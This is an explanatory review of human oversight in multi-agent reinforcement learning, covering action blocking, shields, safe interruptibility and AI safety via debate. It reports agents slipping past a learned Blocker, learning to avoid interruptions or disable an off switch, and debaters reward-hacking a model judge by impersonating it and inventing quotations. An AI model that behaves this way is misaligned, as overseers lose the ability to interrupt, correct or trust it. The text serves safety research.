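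Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, has this problem on a larger scale. Everyone moves at the same time, and attacks often need another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game with any agents other than itself.

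The 2022 system instead learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from a policy cloned from human games. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions ranked first and third by Elo rating. Earlier work had found that planning with such a penalty predicts people's moves at least as well as cloning does and produces much stronger play. A likely reason for the accurate predictions is that people plan too, so a model that combines imitation with some planning resembles them more than one that only imitates.

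The tournament is good evidence that the agents could get along with people, since most of the other players were human. It doesn't measure how well the agents would play against someone who had trained to exploit them.

### Learning without human games

Go is the standard example of a game in which human records turned out to be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues report in their 2021 survey that an agent that taught itself from scratch outperformed an earlier one that had first learned to imitate experts. The two systems also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that imitation made the earlier agent weaker.

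An agent trained without human data can still depend on human help. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objects to descriptions of the Go agent as a blank slate, because its designers gave it the rules, a suitable way to represent the board, and a tree search that it hadn't learned. The search may explain much of the contrast with StarCraft. A program given the rules of Go can simulate moves and their consequences before choosing one, while AlphaStar had to find good strategies by playing them.

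The number of players explains the contrast with Diplomacy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy guarantees the same result against any opponent, so an agent doesn't need to play like people. DORA's success in two-player Diplomacy is consistent with this. With more players, or with partners, an equilibrium policy guarantees much less, because its success may depend on the others following the same convention.

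Human records are therefore most useful when good strategies are too hard to find by trial and error, or when the agent will play with people and has to share their conventions. In a two-player zero-sum game that an agent can explore by itself, they may still save time, but a permanent penalty for unusual play can leave the agent exploitable. Suppose two agents learn rock-paper-scissors with λ = 1, using the person who prefers rock as their model. They settle on about 35% rock, 39% paper and 26% scissors. An opponent can win about 0.095 per round against this policy, compared with 0.15 against the clone and 0 against an agent that had ignored the person. Reducing λ during training would let the agent start from human play without keeping its weaknesses.

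## Forbidden actions, overrides and interruptions

A person who can't demonstrate good play may still know which moves are disastrous, and can prevent them by controlling what the agent does. Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and its overseer wants no more rock. With action masking, the program removes rock before the agent chooses and rescales the other probabilities to 60% and 40%. With action overwriting, the agent chooses freely, but a rule then replaces every rock with, say, paper, so paper comes up 80% of the time. With an interruption, the person takes over for several rounds and then hands back control. (Chung and colleagues used both masking and overwriting in Battlesnake.)

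*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes an agent's virtual policy, which it has learned, from its empirical policy, which describes the actions that actually happen. An agent learns from what happens, so an override can change what it learns as well as what it does.

### Barring moves in advance

Abel and colleagues' protocol program sits between the agent and its environment and can bar actions whatever algorithm the agent uses. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program doesn't pass the action to the environment. Instead, it returns the agent's current cell as the next state, with a reward of −200 or lower, which makes another attempt less likely. The program also stores the blocked move, so the person supervising the agent can stop watching once the list of blocked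 moves is complete.

The person only needs to estimate roughly how good each action is. Suppose their estimates of the action values are off by at most β, and the program bars every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. The best action is never barred, because its estimate can be at most β too low and any other estimate at most β too high. Every action that is still allowed is at most 4β worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this bound for the agent's whole future, but their proof covers only a single decision. An agent that loses 4β at every step can lose 4β/(1 − γ) in total. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the total loss can reach 4, while the stated bound is 0.4.

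In a game, an action's value also depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, paper is worth 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. A person who knows these values and allows for an error of 0.1 would bar both rock and scissors. The agent would then always play paper, which has the maximum exploitability of 1.

Barring even one move can weaken an agent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that can't play rock is safest playing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. An opponent who plays rock a third of the time and scissors two thirds still wins an average of ⅓ of a point per round. Barring a move does no harm if some other move is better against every opponent, as when the barred move would steer a snake into a wall in a game of Snake.

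Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, using a program that limited the paddle's speed. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent played almost as well as a protected one, but its total reward over those actions was about five times worse. Abel and colleagues left games between several agents to future work.

### A person who blocks mistakes, and a program that takes over

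In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers acted as overseers while agents learned three Atari games. They slowed the games down so that they could react in time. Whenever an agent was about to do something disastrous, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

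Nothing in an Atari game is really a disaster, so the researchers chose certain events to treat as disasters. All of them could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer didn't have to be good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a disaster | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No disasters |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No disasters |
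| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Large penalties without blocking didn't work as well, and agents kept causing occasional disasters. In Pong, this happened because the network forgot. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it got no fresh examples of what happened there, and its probability of trying a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

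An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

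The agent found this gap by trial and error because dying increased its reward. A learning opponent would have a similar incentive to steer the game towards positions where the Blocker fails to block the agent's mistakes. It might also benefit from needless blocking, because the researchers deliberately set the Blocker to err on the side of caution. An attack would succeed if the Blocker forbade the only good reply to it. The experiments don't test this, since none of the three games has an opponent that learns.

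The other obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per frame × frames per attempted disaster × disasters needed for training

For Pong, the human time needed was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted disaster × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. But after 200,000 frames, the agent attempted a disaster only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The researchers expected oversight to take at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms to explore.

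Later robotics systems make more use of each intervention, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several of them. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how novel and risky the situation is. HIL-SERL stores people's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's actions needn't be close to optimal. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control, and keeps a person as a backup.

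### Shields for several agents

If someone can write down exactly what must never happen, a program called a shield can work out which actions to block without imitating a person. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields for several agents that learn at once. They write the safety rule in formal logic, combine it with a rough model of the environment, and treat safety as a game between the shield and the environment. They solve this game to find every state from which the shield can prevent violations forever. During training, the shield replaces any combination of actions that would take the agents outside these safe states.

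The shield intervenes only when the agents' combined actions are unsafe, and it changes as few agents' actions as possible. Suppose two agents stand next to each other in a corridor. If the left one stays where it is and the right one tries to move left, the shield makes the right one stay too and gives it a penalty of 1.

A single shield for all agents soon becomes impractical, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations of actions and ten agents have nearly 10 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also tried several smaller shields, each responsible for part of the environment, with agents passing from one to another as they move. In their experiments, both designs kept the agents safe, and the smaller shields scaled better to more agents.

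*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives each agent a shield that can rely on guarantees from the others. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds shields for agents that see only part of the environment, and reports combinations that often reached their targets without collisions.

A shared shield may suit rivals less well than teammates. In the corridor, the shield could also have prevented the collision by moving the left agent out of the way, if there was room, since this too changes only one action. Which agent gives way hardly matters to a team, but it does matter between rivals. A rival can learn to push forward if the shield usually moves the other agent aside.

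A shield can instead protect one agent from others that it doesn't control. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) does this for a learner that shares its environment with other autonomous agents. Between the learner's decisions, the shield calculates how likely each upcoming action is to lead to a safety violation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test in which an adversary tries to catch the learner. The shield plans for the worst case and permits no risk of capture, so the learner can focus on reaching its goal rather than learning to escape by trial and error.

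A worst-case shield has an advantage in competition because its protection doesn't depend on how the opponent plays. But it works only if a safe action exists. In rock-paper-scissors, every move can lose, so a shield that forbade any risk of losing a round would block every move.

### Interruptions for a single learner

RLIF penalizes an agent whenever a person takes over, so the agent learns to avoid whatever makes people intervene. This is useful if the agent learns to avoid the danger, but it might learn to avoid the person instead. Interruptions can have this effect even without a deliberate penalty, because they reduce the agent's reward.

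*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers carrying more important.

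An interruption can be defined by three elements: a rule for when it starts, a policy the agent follows while it lasts, and a probability θ that the agent obeys. A learner is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions, its own policy ends up as good as the best policy for the original task. It should act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning has this property as long as it keeps exploring. It updates an action's value using the best action available in the next state, even if a person then forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates.

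Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruptions. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to the second state for a reward of 1. There it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing the reward of 1 yields a total of 2, while staying in the first state yields 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the total for choosing 1 falls below 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the first state and never enters the one where a person could interrupt it, while Q-learning still prefers to move. Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if its updates use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the person imposed.

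Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its updates use the agent's own choice of next action or the imposed one. The difference between off-policy and on-policy learning doesn't explain the result. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy because it learns about the policy it follows, but the corrected version of Sarsa ignores interruptions and is still on-policy. Langlois and Everitt also show that methods such as evolution strategies, which keep the policies with the highest total reward, have an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce it. An agent trained this way might disable an off switch, or choose actions that don't trigger the overseer's rule.

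An agent can ignore overrides by learning as though its choices always took effect. But it then won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because a damaged motor also makes its actions differ from its choices.

Another solution is to train the agent on human preferences. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent crosses a grid where one cell has a 50% chance of interrupting it by freezing it for the rest of the episode, and pressing a button removes this threat. An agent rewarded for speed learns to press the button. *Parenting* instead trains the agent on a parent's choices between clips, assuming that a parent would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. After 50 queries, the agent's policy didn't include pressing the button in any of 100 trials.

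### Two cars on a narrow road

When there are several learners, making each one safely interruptible on its own isn't enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) explains this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car in front.

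Adam sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns from the interruptions of Adam's car to follow too closely, because the delays reduce its reward more than the small penalty for following closely does. Adam can still take over at any time, but if there is snow on the road, he can't slow down safely.

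The definition for a single learner also doesn't carry over to this setting. It compares the learner's final policy with the best one, but in a game the best policy depends on the other players, and the learners may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, therefore concerns each step of learning, and has two conditions:

1. The agents keep trying every action in every state, even as θ approaches 1.
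2. Given the current state, the action and all the agents' current value estimates, the probability of each possible update doesn't depend on θ.

The first condition limits how quickly interruptions can become reliable. The schedule θ = 1 − c/log t satisfies it, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent obeys 90% of interruptions after about 22,000 steps, but it takes about 485 million steps to reach 95%. A smaller c makes obedience more reliable from the start but slows exploration. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed these schedules for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expect faster ones to work in practice. Still, this property is weaker than what people usually want from an off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility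 as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what each agent can see. Joint action learners observe everyone's actions and keep a value for each combination. They satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use an update rule, such as Q-learning's, that doesn't itself depend on interruptions. An interruption changes which combinations of actions occur, but not their results.

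El Mhamdi and colleagues use a matching game to prove that independent learners, which see only their own actions, can fail. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Each agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value. At every step, an operator tries to force A to play 0 and B to play 1, and each interruption takes effect with probability θ.

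Suppose B currently prefers 1, and A plays 0. A then earns a reward only if B also plays 0. For this to happen, B must escape interruption, which has probability 1 − θ, then explore, which has probability ε, and then happen to pick 0, which has probability ½:

chance that A is rewarded = ε(1 − θ)/2

With ε at 0.2, the chance is 10% without interruptions, 5% when θ is 0.5 and 1% when θ is 0.9. The value that A learns for playing 0 therefore depends on interruptions of B that A can't observe. The change is larger if B prefers 0, because the chance is then (1 − θ)(1 − ε/2), which falls from 90% to 9% as θ rises from 0 to 0.9. A may then learn a low value for a good way of coordinating.

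A joint action learner wouldn't have this problem, because it would record that 0 with 0 gives a reward of 1 and that 0 with 1 gives no reward. Both entries are correct for any θ.

Independent learners can also satisfy the definition if they receive a signal after each step in which any agent was interrupted and don't learn from those steps. In the remaining steps of the matching game, B plays 0 with probability ε/2, or 10%, whatever θ is. This can waste a lot of data. If each of ten agents is interrupted independently 10% of the time, only 35% of the steps remain. With two agents and θ at 0.9, only 1% remain.

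Leaving steps out is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on what the step leads to. If Adam takes over only after his car has started to skid, and the program then deletes the step that led to the skid, the car would learn that driving fast on snow never causes skids. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the operator decides before the outcome is known, but people often intervene because they have just seen something go wrong.

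### Rivals who benefit from an interruption

These results hold for Markov games with any rewards, including competitive ones, but they are harder to apply when the agents are rivals, because the remedy for independent learners requires a rival to ignore information that would help it win. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors normally mixes its moves evenly, but an operator interrupts it in 30% of rounds and makes it play rock. An opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.3 points per round. If the opponent learned only from the uninterrupted rounds, it would see an even mixture and never discover this advantage.

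Teammates that belong to one owner can use the same program, but nobody can make a rival discard useful data. The definition applies to every agent in the game, so a single rival that keeps learning from interruptions violates it. The rival may also not receive the interruption signal, because a team that stops one of its own agents has no reason to tell the other side and may have good reason not to.

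A rival could also learn to provoke interruptions. Suppose a safety driver in a car race brakes whenever another car comes within half a metre. A rival that learns this can crowd the car to make the driver brake, then overtake it. The crowded car may learn exactly as the definition requires and still lose the race, because the definition concerns how agents learn, not how interruptions affect their performance.

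El Mhamdi and colleagues consider a malicious operator, Adam, who interrupts his car to teach Bob's car something dangerous. If the cars' updates don't depend on interruptions, Adam can't bias them directly. But the researchers acknowledge that interruptions make agents visit some states more often than others, which can push the agents towards one of several equilibria. For example, an operator who kept forcing one hunter to hunt hare might make both hunters settle on hare.

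In competitive games, joint action learners also need a way to choose their actions, even when they have correct values for every combination. If an agent predicts its opponent's next move from past play, interruptions affect its choice again, even though they don't affect its values. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that the definition would then have to cover these predictions too. For non-cooperative games they suggest minimax-Q or a related method, Nash-Q, but note that each agent then needs to know the others' values. This is easy in a two-player zero-sum game, because the opponent's values are the agent's own with the sign reversed. An agent using Littman's minimax-Q prepares for the worst possible opponent instead of predicting the actual one, so an opponent's interruptions don't affect its choice of policy. However, the agent also can't take advantage of an opponent that someone keeps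 forcing to play rock.

### Neural networks and handing back control

The proofs for single and multiple learners cover tables of values, where each update changes one entry. In a neural network, training on one state also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work and warned that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe.

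More recent experiments show that interruptions can harm a network in a way that the definitions don't cover. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to cross a 20-metre square among ten other aircraft. The drone saw only part of the traffic, so its network kept a memory of earlier observations. During an override, a supervisor flew the drone while the network kept updating its memory. Conrad and colleagues left the interrupted steps out of the policy updates, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, but the drone still flew worse after the network regained control.

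To measure this, they ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. They left out pairs in which a drone crashed during the override or within 15 steps after it ended, because the supervisor might have caused the crash.

In one test, after a single override of 20 steps, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of the remaining pairs. With four overrides of 5 steps each, this happened in only about 30% of pairs, so one long takeover did more damage than several short ones of the same total length. The damage came partly from the drone's new position and partly from its memory. When the researchers copied the memory from an interrupted flight into an undisturbed one, collisions rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after each override also made collisions more common, because it erased useful information about the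 traffic.

Telling the network whether a supervisor had replaced its last action did help. Three versions of this cut the collision rate after an override from 15% to between 4% and 6%. When a person took over, the same versions also cut the share of pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed, from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. This last test used one operator and 40 flights per version.

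The drone's training also leaves some incentive to avoid interruptions. Conrad and colleagues kept the interrupted steps when they trained the part of the network that predicts future reward, so an action just before an override can still receive credit or blame for what the supervisor did next. Overrides came at random times in training, so the drone couldn't learn to prevent them, but it could learn to if a person stepped in because of what it was doing. The other aircraft weren't learning and had nothing to gain from an override, but a rival that could trigger one would benefit from the poor flying that follows.

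## Games in which a human judge decides the winner

In some games, the only score is the verdict of a human judge, who picks the winner rather than advising a contestant. In a race, by contrast, the first car over the line wins whatever a person thinks, so an agent that a person keeps interrupting can still win.

The two main games of this kind are debate and the preference game. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the one that convinces the judge wins. In a preference game, two policies each produce something, such as a summary of an article, and a policy's payoff is how often people prefer its work to the other's. Debate is a way to help a judge find the truth, while a preference game is a way to find a model that satisfies people's preferences, which are taken as given.

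### How a debate works

People can't give useful feedback on an answer they can't check. As a remedy, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on the following game:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states its answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
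5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The agents train by self-play. People don't have to judge every training debate, since a second model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the debate can stop at step 2, because the model only has to answer the question.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each picks the most damaging reply instead of listing every argument for each place, so the exchange follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice who can't tell whether an opening move is good can still watch two strong players finish the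 game and count the score.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, Alice could say how many primes there are below a million, and how many of those are below half a million. If her total is wrong, her figure for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half, and so on. After 20 rounds one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice therefore loses if her total is false and Bob plays well.

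In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time who checks a single agent's answers can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues tested a very small version of debate. Two agents saw a handwritten digit, and one had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest agent didn't have to name its digit in advance, because it could then change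 which digit it argued for in response to the honest agent's moves. The agents chose pixels by searching through possible games and hadn't learned to debate. They also couldn't lie about a pixel, although a debater who quotes from a document could misquote it.

### How the honest side can lose

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes cases in which he can't tell which part of an argument is wrong, and calls these obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. She splits this into many smaller claims, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so he knows at least one of the smaller claims is false. But he can't find out which one, because nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers.

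The proposed solution lets Bob estimate the probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of naming the false one. If one claim in 100 is false, he can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which claim is false either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. The guarantee for honest debaters requires further assumptions about how far small errors in these estimates can spread. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), addresses a related weakness of the original theory, which puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It shows that for some protocols, the side with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

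The judge can also be the weak point. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worried that people may stick to their existing beliefs. They suggested using majority votes, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

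*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily rhetoric sways people. In the debates, language models accused different suspects in four detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, by making them longer, adding jargon, including fallacies or repeating early information. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

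On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The 30% of people who could identify the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% against 63%). The effect may be smaller for ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one model judge.

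Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41% of the time when it spoke second. The difference could come from speaking order or from the stories themselves, because that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two.

### Debates between models that haven't trained to win

Most debate experiments prompt existing models to debate, without training them on the judge's verdicts. These experiments can show whether a debate helps the judge, but not what happens when models learn which arguments win.

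Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, with three turns each of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges instead took part in a consultancy, in which a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions. The model judges below had no instructions about what to believe beforehand. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

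| Judge | Format | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Unlike consultancy, debate helped people, although those who saw debates started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Voting helped further, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 to 63%.

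Debate was much less reliable for model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy and sharply lowered Gemma's, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Many of the model judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could easily lower their accuracy overall.

According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without this advantage, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above a certain level of ability, as when Claude Opus 4.5 judges the slightly stronger Opus 4.6. Other results from the same group suggest that the debaters must also be better than the judge at recognising right answers.

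### Models that learn to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate, but few experiments have tried it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), models learned by self-play to debate questions about long texts. Model judges answered more accurately after hearing debaters that had been trained to win. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in the same way.

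The most detailed test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. One copy of the trained model, Alice, solved the problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In the control condition, Alice trained without Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

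Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The results after the peak matter more, because on questions without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Accuracy stayed near its peak when Bob was included.

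But Bob learned to fool the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more accurate. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he stopped doing so during training because his reward came only from votes against Alice.

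Another test bears directly on the premise that lies are easy to refute. The researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions himself, but he made slow progress on this task, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to convince this judge.

In the original proposal, both agents may choose the true answer. But Kenton and colleagues' critic had to attack every solution, and in most of the other experiments one side had to defend a falsehood. A critic might behave better if it had a reason to agree with correct solutions. None of these training experiments used human judges, so it is still unknown whether people would resist a debater trained against them.

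### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose people compare three answers to a question and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. No reward score can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference in every pair instead of 60%.

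This can happen without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose 60% of people divide equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, while the other 40% choose at random. The totals are then exactly the ones above, even though each person in the first group has a consistent ranking.

A model that always gives A is a poor choice, since people prefer C to A 60% of the time and a rival could always give C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time does better. If its rival always gives A, people prefer the model's answer 50% of the time when it is A, 40% when it is B and 60% when it is C, for an average of 50%. The average is the same against a rival that always gives B or always gives C, and so against any mixture of the three, which means that no rival can do better than break even, just as in rock-paper-scissors.

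Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned this into a training method. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. Training then looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In other words, π* does as well as possible against the rival that suits people best in comparison with it. If both players use π*, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

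The developer wants only one model and needs to train only one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves this from the symmetry of the game. If two copies start identical and use the same learning rule, they face the same problem at every step and make the same changes, so the second copy is unnecessary. In the paper's method, the agent attempts a task several times, and the reward for each attempt is the share of the other attempts it beats. The guarantee covers the average of all the policies during training, because the latest policy may keep cycling without settling.

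The new method was tested on simulated movement tasks, with programs supplying the preferences. When the preferences were circular, training on a reward model always led to a single behaviour, while the new method found the right mixture of behaviours.

The difference also shows when a circle is uneven. Suppose people prefer C to A only 55% of the time, and the other two preferences stay at 60%. A then wins the most comparisons and gets the highest reward score, so a model trained to maximise reward always gives A, even though people prefer C to A. At the Nash equilibrium, the model gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and no rival is preferred to it more than half the time. In a similar example from Munos and colleagues, a tiny change in who is judging makes the reward-trained model switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium barely changes.

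### How often circles occur

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward score can match the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also showed that when at least three people rank answers partly at random, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

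If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the equilibrium is to give that answer, even if majority preferences among the others form a circle. Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is a mixture of answers exactly when no such winner exists. With three judges, the chance of a winner falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers make it about half as large. This result assumes a limit on how much more attractive one answer can be than another, so it fits questions of taste or opinion better than questions with one clearly correct answer.

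### Staying near the starting model

In practice, the objective usually includes a penalty for leaving the starting model μ:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)

This is the same measure of distance that keeps game-playing agents close to human records, and τ sets how strongly it applies. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for using it. It keeps the trained model close to answers that the preference model can judge accurately, and it keeps the policy random. Munos and colleagues give a third reason, which is that it guarantees a single equilibrium.

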